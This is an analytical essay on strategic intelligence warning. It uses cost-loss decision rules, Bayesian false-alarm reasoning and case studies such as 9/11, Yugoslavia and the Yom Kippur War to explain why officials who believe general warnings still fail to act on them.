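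Pillar also attacked the Commission directly in *Unintelligent Design*, an essay in The National Interest. He accused it of catering to the public's desire for someone to blame and of promoting a reorganisation of the agencies as the solution. He attributed the delays in putting names on watchlists to officers who used existing procedures carelessly, or who had so many reports to read that a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. He argued that reorganisation would not eliminate such errors. This seems right about the overlooked cable on Hazmi's flight. It is less convincing about the absence of any indicators for an attack with aircraft, which was a gap in the Counterterrorist Center's programme of work rather than an individual officer's mistake.

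Considerable evidence supports the policy-failure argument. In January 2001 Clarke asked Rice for a decision at the highest level on whether al Qaeda was "a first order threat", and he was still asking on 4 September. But the strategic analysis was weaker than Morell and Pillar suggest. The last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks dated from 1997, gave Bin Ladin three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. The head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 wrote a few months before the attacks that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism. The agencies sent senior officials many alarming articles but never produced a full account of al Qaeda's strategy that might have forced the decision Clarke wanted.

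Davis's conclusion that officials believed the warning they received has much the same problem. He wrote in January 2003, before the text of the August article or the Commission's findings were public, that the agencies had communicated "clearly and often" that a major attack within the United States was increasingly likely. The later record fits his conclusion for attacks on Americans in general, but not for attacks at home. Only one of the first 36 PDB items on Bin Ladin and al Qaeda in 2001 was devoted to an attack inside the country, and the FBI kept telling other agencies that it had no credible evidence of one. Officials believed in the threat abroad and acted on it, but most of them regarded an attack at home only as a possibility they could not exclude.

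Another difficulty for all these accounts is that the 9/11 Commission could not be certain the summer's reports had anything to do with the September plot. Some may have concerned other operations, including ones that arrests abroad disrupted. The reports therefore cannot prove that the agencies "saw 9/11 coming". But a government can reasonably be judged by its response to the danger it knew about, and the case against the domestic response holds even if every June report concerned a plot against an embassy in the Gulf.

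In Grønning and Stenslie's terms, the United States suffered both a Type A failure, because its intelligence services did not detect the plot, and a Type B failure, because its officials did too little at home about the general danger. Correcting the Type B failure might not have prevented the attacks. Clarke conceded that his own policy advice would not have prevented them even if the administration had adopted it at once, since it dealt mainly with al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan.

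Measures inside the United States had a better chance of working. The 9/11 Commission listed several that a serious study of suicide hijackings could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and new instructions for crews. Officials could have taken these measures without knowing the date or a hijacker's name, but someone would have had to take the scenario seriously before it had ever happened and persuade airlines and Congress to accept the expense. The Commission admitted that a costly change in air defence alone "would have been a tough sell."

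## When a general warning justifies action: probability, cost and false alarms

Stronger cockpit doors cost the same whether or not anyone ever tries to break through them. An official who believes a general warning still has to judge whether a particular measure is worth its price. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this. A measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that the harmful event happens in the period the measure covers, r is the share of the loss the measure would prevent, L is the loss if nobody acts, and C is the cost of the measure. The left side is the loss the measure prevents on average.

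The rule comes from the cost-loss model used in weather forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922 and derives the rule for cases such as ice on a road. Treating the road costs C each night, whether or not ice forms. Leaving it untreated costs nothing on a clear night and L on an icy one, so over many nights with the same probability p of ice, the average cost is p × L. Treating the road is therefore cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L. Richardson assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(r × L).

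Thresholds for action in ordinary business are often low. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the crop even when the chance of damaging weather is only 3%. A neighbour whose fruit is worth less, or whose equipment costs more, has a higher ratio and can reasonably decide not to act on the same forecast.

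Grabo made a similar point about war. If analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, she wrote, the United States would probably have dispersed the fleet. This is a guess about history, but the rule supports it, because moving ships for a short time is a small burden compared with losing them. Her 10% applies to a specific place and, by implication, a short period. A 10% chance of an attack somewhere in the Pacific within a year would have been a much weaker reason to disperse the fleet.

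### What a date is worth

The invented example of the fuel depots shows how much the period matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the minister's analysts put the chance of a serious attack in the coming year at 20%, that an attack would cause a loss of 10,000, and that each available measure would prevent half of that loss. Each measure would then save an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 1,000.

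| Measure | Cost | Expected saving | Worth taking? | Lowest probability that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for the whole year, at 10 a day | 3,650 | 1,000 | No | 73% |
| Alert for ten days, if the whole 20% falls within them | 100 | 1,000 | Yes | 2% |
| Lasting measure, such as fences | 400 | 1,000 | Yes | 8% |

The year-long alert is not worth its cost, because each day of guards and overtime costs 10 and prevents an average loss of less than 3. If the analysts could narrow the danger to a shorter period, the minister could justify an alert of up to 100 days. Knowing the place would also help, since guarding one depot is cheaper than guarding them all.

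The fences work equally well all year, so the case for them doesn't depend on knowing when an attack will come. If they last ten years and the danger persists, that case is stronger than the table shows. A general warning can therefore justify preparedness where it cannot justify an alert. Not every lasting measure is worth buying, however. Fences that cost 1,200 and lasted only a year would not be, nor would the cheaper ones if the chance of attack were 5%.

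The open-ended advisory of 3 August 2001 was a poor basis for keeping warships at sea for months, but a better one for reinforcing cockpit doors or expanding no-fly lists. To weigh the cost of such measures against the expected loss from an attack, an official would still have needed an estimate of p, the probability of an attack, which the President's Daily Brief of 6 August did not contain.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

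Indicators can help narrow a general warning, but if the danger is rare, most of the alarms they prompt will be false even when the indicators are good. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack threatens in 1 week out of 100. The indicators produce an alarm in 90% of the dangerous weeks, but also in 10% of the quiet ones. In 1,000 weeks there will be 10 dangerous weeks, with 9 alarms, and 990 quiet weeks, with 99 alarms. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real, or about 8%. In the notation of the theorem,

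P(danger | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

Even if the indicators caught every dangerous week, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 9%. Reducing false alarms to 1% of quiet weeks instead would raise it to 48%, because quiet weeks far outnumber dangerous ones.

The term "false-alarm rate" can be confusing here. In the example, 10% of quiet weeks produce an alarm, but 92% of alarms are false. Weather researchers usually call the second figure the false-alarm ratio, and people who receive the warnings notice this one.

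An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. In the depot example, a week's alert costs 70. Before an alarm, when the chance of attack is 1%, the expected saving from an alert is 50, so the minister should not order one. After an alarm, the expected saving is about 417, so the minister should order an alert every time, even though on average 11 out of 12 will be unnecessary.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this reasoning to Aesop's fable. They assume that each response costs $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work, and that a wolf attack costs $600 in lost sheep, at three sheep per attack. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms,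 and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have overestimated how rational they were.

Which warning system is better also depends on the cost of protection relative to the loss. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares two European forecasting systems. In some southern European cities, the system that misses fewer events is better where protection is cheap relative to the loss, and the one with fewer false alarms is better where protection is expensive.

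### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The best-known military example is from the first winter of the Second World War, when Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, gave the Dutch military attaché in Berlin some of the warnings of these attacks. According to Grabo, the warnings were valid when issued, but each postponement made them look false, and the disbelief that built up discredited the last warning. Neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

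Grabo's advice was to teach officials that attacks are often postponed, so that they don't relax when a predicted date passes. She did not think analysts could solve the problem by withholding warnings in case the enemy changed his mind. She also rejected always reporting the worst case, because that would use up an intelligence service's credibility. Her advice is sensible, but officials who follow it would have to maintain an alert that the cost-loss rule may no longer support.

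Experiments can test the cry-wolf effect, the loss of response after false alarms, more directly. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each simulated night they could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. In one experiment, a computer aid gave the advice that would save the most money over time. Because salting was cheap, the aid recommended it on 42 of 60 nights, and on 25 of those the roads did not freeze. On average, players followed the advice for only three nights before abandoning it.

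In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) then varied the number of false alarms. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. For different groups, the decision aid recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance, which produced false-alarm ratios of 68%, 64%, 60% and 53%. The cry-wolf effect was significant but only moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. However, the ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to a threat for which 95% of alarms are false.

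Evidence from real tornadoes is divided on whether false alarms make warnings less effective. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Most respondents did not know the ratio and tended to think warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report taking shelter.

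Deaths are a firmer measure than people's recollections of what they did, and the counties in the surveys differed little, since the average false-alarm ratio was already close to 90%. False alarms therefore probably reduce response, though they don't eliminate it. LeClerc cites hurricane research which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. All this evidence concerns students and residents, not ministers, who receive far more warnings and can ask the analysts what went wrong.

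If false alarms do reduce compliance, forecasters might do better to warn less often. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who obey warnings rises with the probability threshold for issuing them. In the simplest version, where protection costs very little and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, whereas the plain cost-loss rule would put it close to zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which Roulston and Smith thought imperfect compliance might justify.

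Their result is less encouraging for rare dangers. When confident forecasts are uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because forecasts are hardly ever strong enough to persuade such people to act. An intelligence service that protected its credibility by warning of a rare catastrophe only when it was nearly certain might almost never issue a warning.

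### Probabilities in words and in numbers

The cost-loss rule requires a numerical probability, but intelligence services have usually preferred to express probability in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

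Grabo noted that words such as "probably" and "might" convey different likelihoods even to people who have long discussed the evidence together. Agencies have tried to fix this with official lists that tie each term to a range of probabilities. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built alternative lists from evidence about what readers think the words mean. Readers understood these better than the lists of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

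Many intelligence officers resist stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that a figure such as 65% will look more scientific than it is and push officials into rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The officials read invented scenarios about a possible operation, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some read the probabilities in words and others in equivalent numbers, so that "likely" became 65%. All of them rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

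Numbers made officials more cautious in a group of 199 who read only a hostage-rescue scenario. Their average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read more and less favourable versions of all three scenarios, numbers had no significant effect on support for acting overall, though they did lower it in the middle version of the hostage rescue. Support for acting dropped more clearly across the scenarios in an online sample of 1,458 members of the public. The results do not bear out the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, but the size of the opposite effect depends a good deal on the case.

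These results don't apply directly to warnings. In the experiment, acting meant launching a risky operation, so waiting was the cautious choice. Someone who has just received a warning is usually deciding whether to take a precaution, and waiting is the riskier choice. An official who is given a number may still ask for more information, which does little harm when the danger is years away, as long as the requests don't continue until the danger arrives.

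LeClerc's road-salting game comes closer to the problem of warning, because players had to act to take the precaution. Players who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more than players who saw only a predicted temperature. But they took too many risks when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just above the point at which salting was worth its cost, apparently because a chance of about one in five seemed too small to act on. Players who received both the probability and explicit advice did best.

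*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar pattern from another game in which players could pay to avoid a loss. Flat recommendations were better at keeping people to their usual course, while probabilities were better at getting them to take unusual protective action. A flat recommendation to take such action sounded certain, so it lost more credibility when nothing happened. Giving players both kept most of the benefit of each, but merely explaining how forecasters turned risks into recommendations did little.

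For strategic warning, this suggests giving officials a probability along with the threshold that justifies each measure, so they can see that 20% is more than enough to justify the fences. Someone on the policy side would have to supply the thresholds.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities for questions about world affairs. Those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially among the least accurate participants. Training may reduce such problems. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved them.

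### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works well for road ice because forecasters have records of thousands of cold nights. Estimates of p for a political or military danger are often little more than informed opinion. Before the raid that killed Bin Ladin in 2011, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the suspected compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation". Averaging such estimates can hide the most useful information. Grabo thought that a consensus that hid disagreement was dangerous, because the minority had been right more often than not in past failures.

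A dispute about p matters only when the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. If one analyst puts the chance of an attack on the depots at 10% and another at 60%, both estimates justify the fences and neither justifies the year-long alert, so the minister doesn't need to settle the argument. But for a danger that has never occurred, estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody may know how much of the loss a measure would prevent.

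The rule also minimises average loss over many decisions, which is a strange aim if a single loss would be ruinous. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protection. With a moderately skilful forecasting system, average loss was lowest when warnings were issued on 8% of days without the hazard, but very large monthly losses were smallest when the figure was 23%. Officials who mainly want to avoid catastrophe should therefore tolerate considerably more false alarms than the rule implies. Grabo similarly argued that even tenuous evidence that terrorists were preparing to detonate a nuclear weapon in a US city would call for action.

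When many threats compete for one budget, officials also have to choose among the measures that pass the test. Suppose the minister has 1,000 to spend and receives five warnings, each with a measure that costs 400 and saves 1,000 on average. All five pass, but the minister can fund only two. Davis wanted strategic warning to inform this choice, which means analysts need to show how each danger compares with the other four, as well as that it is serious.

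Mobilising an army may change the probability of an attack, whereas salting a road has no effect on the temperature. Grabo pointed out that a large mobilisation might deter an attack or provoke a pre-emptive strike that would otherwise not have come. Officials may therefore have good reasons to be more restrained than their intelligence officers would like, above all when the war they fear is nuclear. Fences and fire crews threaten nobody, which is another advantage of preparedness over a visible alert.

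Finally, the people who pay for a measure are often not the people it protects. If the company that owns the depots has to buy the fences for 400, but would bear only 30% of the damage from a fire, its expected saving is 300, so it will refuse. The nearby town, which would bear the rest, may have no say. The government can pay for the fences or order the company to build them, but then a minister has to accept the cost or face the company's objections.

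## Why officials who believe a general warning still do not act

A minister who believes the March memo and sees that the fences would be worth their price may still leave the depots as they are. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), written for the Carnegie Corporation, a US foundation, examines this kind of inaction. Alexander George was a political scientist, and Jane Holl directed the foundation's commission on preventing deadly conflict. They focused mainly on civil wars, failing states and mass killings, which often build up in plain view, so governments seldom lack warning of them. More often, officials watch them develop and respond only after they have become disasters.

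George and Holl argued that many useful responses don't require a high-confidence warning. Officials tend to treat a warning as a request for one large decision, such as sending troops, and wait for evidence strong enough to justify it. But a government can seek better information, send an envoy or draw up a plan on much weaker evidence. In the cost-loss rule, these steps have a low C, so even a small p justifies them. The fuel minister could order a survey of the fences the same afternoon, though the survey might then become a reason to postpone work on the fences.

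They also argued that inaction is sometimes a choice. Officials may understand a warning and decide that their country has too little at stake, or that stepping in would draw it into a conflict it cannot control. A clearer warning would not change that decision, though to an outsider it looks the same as a failure to understand. Anyone who calls such a case a missed opportunity has to show that the officials had a better option at the time and that it would probably have worked.

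### What holds officials back

Specialists rarely issue warnings, but senior officials receive them routinely, as Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, explains in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020). Experts read a narrow range of good sources on one subject. Senior officials hear warnings from every side, usually with a request for money attached, and learn to look for the interest behind each claim. Even a warning they believe has to displace something else they believe. They also lack time to read. Richard Betts, a political scientist, recalled in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could never read all the intelligence relevant to his own work. Agencies sometimes add to the load. Davis reports that a senior policymaker was indignant at analysts who seemed to be issuing warnings to meet weekly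 deadlines and quotas.

The Yugoslav estimate of October 1990 predicted that the federal state would stop functioning within a year and probably dissolve within two. In *Unheeded Warning of War*, a case study for the CIA, Treverton and Miles (2015) asked why such a clear forecast had so little effect. For some policymakers, the estimate had little bearing on their main concerns and could not compete with them. Washington was then preparing for a possible war over Kuwait, and Germany had reunited only two weeks earlier. Officials who knew Yugoslavia well did pay attention, but found the grim message hard to accept. Gentry and Gordon write in their textbook that policymakers ignored the estimate because it was unwelcome, which seems to fit these specialists better than their busier colleagues.

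Preconceptions about an adversary can also keep officials from acting on a warning they accept in general. They agree that the danger exists but do not expect it to materialise this year. This expectation is usually correct, which makes it hard to give up. Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. The man reputedly said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, and that he denied them each time and was wrong only twice.

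According to Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982), Stalin had abundant warning in 1941 of Germany's designs on the Soviet Union, but believed he could avert an attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Because he thought preparing could provoke the attack, further evidence of German hostility could make him more reluctant to prepare. Fear of provocation is sometimes reasonable, as Grabo's point about mobilisation shows. But it depends on a judgement about what the other side wants, and a warning that only repeats that the other side is dangerous does not address that judgement.

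Acting on a warning can hurt officials politically, and the measures they take may prove unnecessary. Davis's phrase "inconvenient warning" refers to this obstacle. Besides spending money on the measures themselves, officials may have to inconvenience the public, anger special interests and take money or authority away from established agencies. The people who lose by these measures know it and complain at once, while nobody can identify the people the measures will save. Davis also reports that policy officials complained that the intelligence agencies, in their periodic warnings, showed little sense of how wrenching the implied shift of resources would be. An official who is told only about the danger has to find out separately what a response would involve, usually from the people who would lose by it.

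Israel's leaders faced this problem before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War. They had received warning but were reluctant to call up their reserves, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how to judge warnings. Mobilising would have damaged the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

It is hard to prove that cost was the obstacle in any given case, because officials who half believe a warning behave much like officials who believe it but object to the cost of acting. One useful check is whether they took the cheap measures. Cost could explain why nobody reinforced cockpit doors in 2001, but hardly why nobody told the FBI's field offices to question their informants.

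A better explanation for that omission is that nobody took responsibility for the response, since the White House, the attorney general and the FBI each left the domestic agencies to someone else. This happens easily when a danger is general. An attack on the fuel supply, for example, concerns the police, the energy ministry, the fire service and the depot owners, and each can accept the warning but rightly say that most of the work belongs to the others. Davis found a similar split between warning and planning. Intelligence officers hoped policymakers would take their strategic warnings seriously, while policymakers drew up contingency plans in the hope that useful intelligence would arrive.

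The main exception Davis cites is the Cold War effort to estimate and counter future Soviet nuclear weapons. The agencies timed this work to the Pentagon's yearly procurement planning and Congress's budget calendar, so the warnings reached people who already had to make decisions by a set date. Few other dangers have had such a large permanent organisation waiting for warnings about them, so the arrangement would be hard to copy in full. But attaching a warning to an existing budget deadline takes little effort.

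Even willing officials with clear authority cannot act on a warning if they see no useful action to take. The Yugoslav estimate stated that the United States and its European allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity, according to the US State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*. Treverton and Miles found that the estimate contained no analysis of opportunities to influence the outcome. A reader who believed the estimate could reasonably conclude that there was no decision to make. But it also predicted bitter communal violence, and governments could have asked separately how to limit that violence or protect people from it, even if they could do little to preserve unity.

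In conflict prevention, even robust early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action and seldom come with a set of preventive measures, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*. Officials then have to devise a response while the crisis is developing, and that work competes with problems that already have plans.

The last obstacle is that officials may have nothing to show for acting successfully on a warning. A warning that prompts effective preparations can look like a false alarm, and Grønning and Stenslie write in their KCSI article that intelligence services may then become more cautious about issuing the next one. The problem is worse for strategic warnings than for tactical ones. British authorities could point to a particular plot when they stopped al Qaeda from blowing up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives in 2006,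 but a minister who puts up fences will never hear about the four people they deterred from attacking.

Something similar happened in Israel five months before the Yom Kippur War. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did in October, but none came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility in his disputes with intelligence officers and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. In October he was right, but he failed to influence his colleagues. Betts took this account from another scholar, Michael Handel, so it is a plausible reconstruction rather than a measured effect.

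Much of the evidence for these obstacles comes from case studies in which several of them operated together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. In 1990, for example, policymakers were busy, read the estimate with Cold War habits of mind and had no proposed course of action to consider, and removing any one of these obstacles might have changed nothing.

### Warning as persuasion

*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating a warning as an attempt to persuade, and asking why some warnings succeed and others fail instead of why officials ignore them. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), the opening chapter of their book *Warning about War*, distinguishes degrees of success. A warning may lead officials to pay more attention, to change their views, or to mobilise for preventive action. Many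 warnings are believed and achieve the first two but not the third.

In their theory, the result of a warning depends on its source, message, recipient and context. Their main cases are the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the 2004 Darfur crisis, the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine in 2013 and 2014. They compared officials who warned their own superiors with journalists and non-governmental organisations that warned from outside.

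Meyer reports that the most effective warners tended to have earned the decision-maker's trust through earlier contact and to have a good record of past analysis. They understood the decision-maker's agenda, shared the same broad political outlook, and were willing to take professional risks. Ambassadors, for example, have sometimes sent a formal diplomatic note instead of another routine report to show that this message was different. Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, went much further in 2004, risking his career by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio.

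If officials listen most readily to people who share their political outlook, the warnings they most need will tend to come from the people they trust least, because those warnings contradict their view of the world. Meyer suggests that a warner who lacks credibility should go through someone who has it, such as a member of an official expert committee, or join others in an open letter. This may get the warning delivered, though an intermediary who shares the official's outlook may also soften it.

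Meyer and his colleagues often found warnings vague or hedged. They recommend stating how likely the event is, when it might happen, how large it would be and what officials could do about it today. A warner who proposes something politically unthinkable may lose credibility, but proposing only what officials already consider feasible may leave out the one measure that would work.

Recipients differ in what they find convincing. Many foreign-policy leaders trust secret reports from human sources more than expert judgements based on public information, while others prefer indicators and statistical models. Recipients also differ in what they care about. In one of the most successful warnings in the research, the warner described the humanitarian suffering but also explained that the conflict would matter to evangelical Christians at home and might lose votes, which gave officials a reason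 to attend to a distant danger despite their other business.

How officials respond to a warning depends partly on the last crisis they remember. Governments took preventive action against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001, and Meyer thinks fresh lessons from the war in neighbouring Kosovo helped. A recent crisis makes the danger easier to imagine, and it probably also leaves behind plans and experienced staff. But it can mislead officials who assume the next danger will resemble the last, so Meyer advises warners to spell out the similarities and differences.

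Persuasion explains, for example, why two governments react differently to warnings of the same war, which a general complaint that politicians don't listen cannot explain. It is best at explaining whether an official notices a warning and believes it, and explains less about what happens afterwards. A briefing might convince the fuel minister completely, but it would neither settle which ministry should pay for the fences nor produce a design for them. The list of traits also comes from comparing cases rather than from experiments, and some of the causation may run the other way, since warners gain a reputation for being persuasive partly because officials have listened to them before.

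### Decisions that come too late

Betts blames leaders' decisions more than the warnings they receive. In *Surprise Attack* he describes the German offensive in Western Europe, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli wars as full of missed opportunities to react to warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he traces the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and only secondarily to analysts who fail to detect the relevant facts.

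Surprise can succeed despite good warning because responding takes time, and officials use up much of the available time deciding what to do. Suppose analysts know ten months ahead that a group will attack the depots, and fences take eight months to build. That leaves two months to decide. If officials spend one month checking the report and two months arguing about the budget, the fences will be a month late, even though the warning was early, accurate and believed. Each delay may be reasonable by itself, since checking avoids a false alarm and consulting the depot owners avoids a lawsuit.

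Ikani describes the intelligence scholar James Wirtz's idea that a warning becomes less and less useful after a critical point, because too little time remains to mobilise. For example, the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action. A strategic warning with years of lead time can create a milder version of this problem, because officials do not have to decide in any particular week and the critical point can pass without anyone noticing.

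Betts concluded that reform cannot eliminate such failures, because many of their causes are dilemmas in which fixing one error encourages another. For example, a rule to trust finished assessments would have helped in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when US decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. The same rule would have done harm before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, when finished assessments played down the chance of war and officials disregarded fresh signs that contradicted them.

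Reorganising the agencies has a similarly poor record in Betts's account. After the 1973 war, proposals in Israel included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more autonomy for civilian intelligence and a central unit to evaluate reports. Betts matched six such proposals with arrangements that already existed in the United States, whose own agencies had failed to foresee the same war. He was equally doubtful about appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, and about always planning for the worst case. He thought such remedies either took more time than leaders could spare or caused new problems. Davis later observed that some officials regarded the CIA's exercises in alternative analysis as analysis for its own sake and largely ignored them. Betts returned to the theme decades later in *Enemies of Intelligence*, and the CIA's review of the book supports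 his view that a "zero defects" standard gets in the way of effective reform.

Despite the word "inevitable" in the essay's subtitle, his argument implies only that some failures will always occur, not that a given failure was unavoidable or that governments cannot reduce their number. The six reforms didn't prevent surprise in 1973, but nobody knows how many other surprises they prevented. The argument is a strong reason to avoid any plan that depends on leaders making a fast, correct decision at the last moment. Measures already in place, and decisions officials have made in advance, depend less on such a decision.

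### Persuasion and advocacy

If warning is persuasion, a warner who fails to produce action may seem to have failed. Meyer criticizes analysts and outside experts who are content to be "heard and understood" and don't press officials to give the matter priority. Proctor also includes persuasion among the seven principles of warning and calls the people who carry out explicit warning "heralds and advocates", but considers them successful once they have prompted a decision.

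Ikani sets out in more detail what an informed decision requires. The study grades a warning separately on its analysis, its passage through the organisation and its political reception, each on a scale from complete failure to full success. Full success means that officials receive the warning while it can still help, are receptive to it, understand the outcome it describes and know that they are responsible for considering a response. They may then dismiss it, provided they do so "on substance". A warning that everyone in 2001 had read and understood would still fall short of full success if each reader thought the response was somebody else's job.

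Judging warners by whether officials act gives them a reason to exaggerate. Ikani notes that analysts who want a better reception may simplify their findings. A persuasive warning can also be wrong, and acting on it then makes matters worse. US intelligence warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and President Bush invaded in 2003. The weapons did not exist, and Grønning and Stenslie point out that the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. Historians disagree about how far the intelligence caused the invasion, but judged only by the action that followed, it would rank among the most successful warnings of its time.

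Davis's answer to such worries was to divide the work. Analysts should identify the available measures and evaluate their costs and benefits, while policymakers recommend and choose. Analysts can then discuss what to do without campaigning for a particular option. Davis also wanted policymakers to take part in every stage of warning, from choosing topics to selecting indicators, so that they would recognise their own thinking in the result and find it less inconvenient.

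Davis saw that close contact between analysts and policymakers could let policymakers dominate the analysis, as they had at times over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. He argued that leaders should tolerate no abuses, but that separating the two sides would only make analysts irrelevant. He cited a 1996 commission on US intelligence, which had judged that officials ignored analysis for lack of contact, and that this was a greater problem than contact distorting it. Davis's paper appeared in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. The war does not refute the commission's judgment, but it suggests that "zero tolerance" of abuses is a weak safeguard when a government badly wants a particular answer.

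Davis's division of labour still seems the best available compromise for an intelligence service, if analysts apply it strictly. They should press hard for a decision, because a memo is no use if officials don't read it, but they should not press for a particular outcome. In the depot case, they would insist on seeing the minister, give the 20% estimate with the reasons it might be wrong, and explain what the fences and the alert would cost and save. They would then ask who will decide and by what date. A minister who refuses the fences after that meeting has made a political judgement and can answer for it. Analysts can't fully separate pressing for a decision from influencing it, because they choose which options to present, and including the option of doing nothing helps only a little.

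Outside experts and campaigners have no duty to be neutral and may recommend whatever they like. This freedom makes them less credible, because officials who are used to looking for the interest behind a claim will find one more easily in theirs.

### The warnings nobody studies

Nearly all the well-known cases of unheeded warning ended in disaster, because disasters lead people to look for missed warnings. Researchers who know the outcome can find messages that seem to predict it and overlook how those messages read at the time. Meyer and his colleagues found that writers on conflict tend to overestimate how many warnings officials received and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Their book examines this problem using the Rwandan genocide. Readers who know that a genocide followed can easily mistake a report about violence or political tension for a warning of genocide.

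Two other groups of cases are mostly missing. Hardly anyone investigates the warnings that officials ignored and that came to nothing, so inaction seems wrong more often than it was. Inaction also seems more common than it was, because the warnings that officials heeded in time are missing too. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, said in its introduction to an interview with Betts that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. Many thwarted attacks also remain secret.

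Suppose officials receive 100 general warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and ignore them all. About ten disasters follow, and the other 90 or so warnings come to nothing. An inquiry into each disaster finds that somebody warned the government and nobody listened. The public concludes that ignoring warnings leads to disaster, because it hears only about the warnings that came true.

But whether the officials were right depends on what they could have known and done when they decided, not on how many cases stayed quiet. Ikani quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis as saying that people may be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones." If each warning called for fences that were worth building at a probability of 8%, the officials were wrong all 100 times, including the 90 times when nothing happened. But if each called for a year-long alert that only a 73%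 chance would justify, they were right every time, even in the ten cases that ended in disaster.

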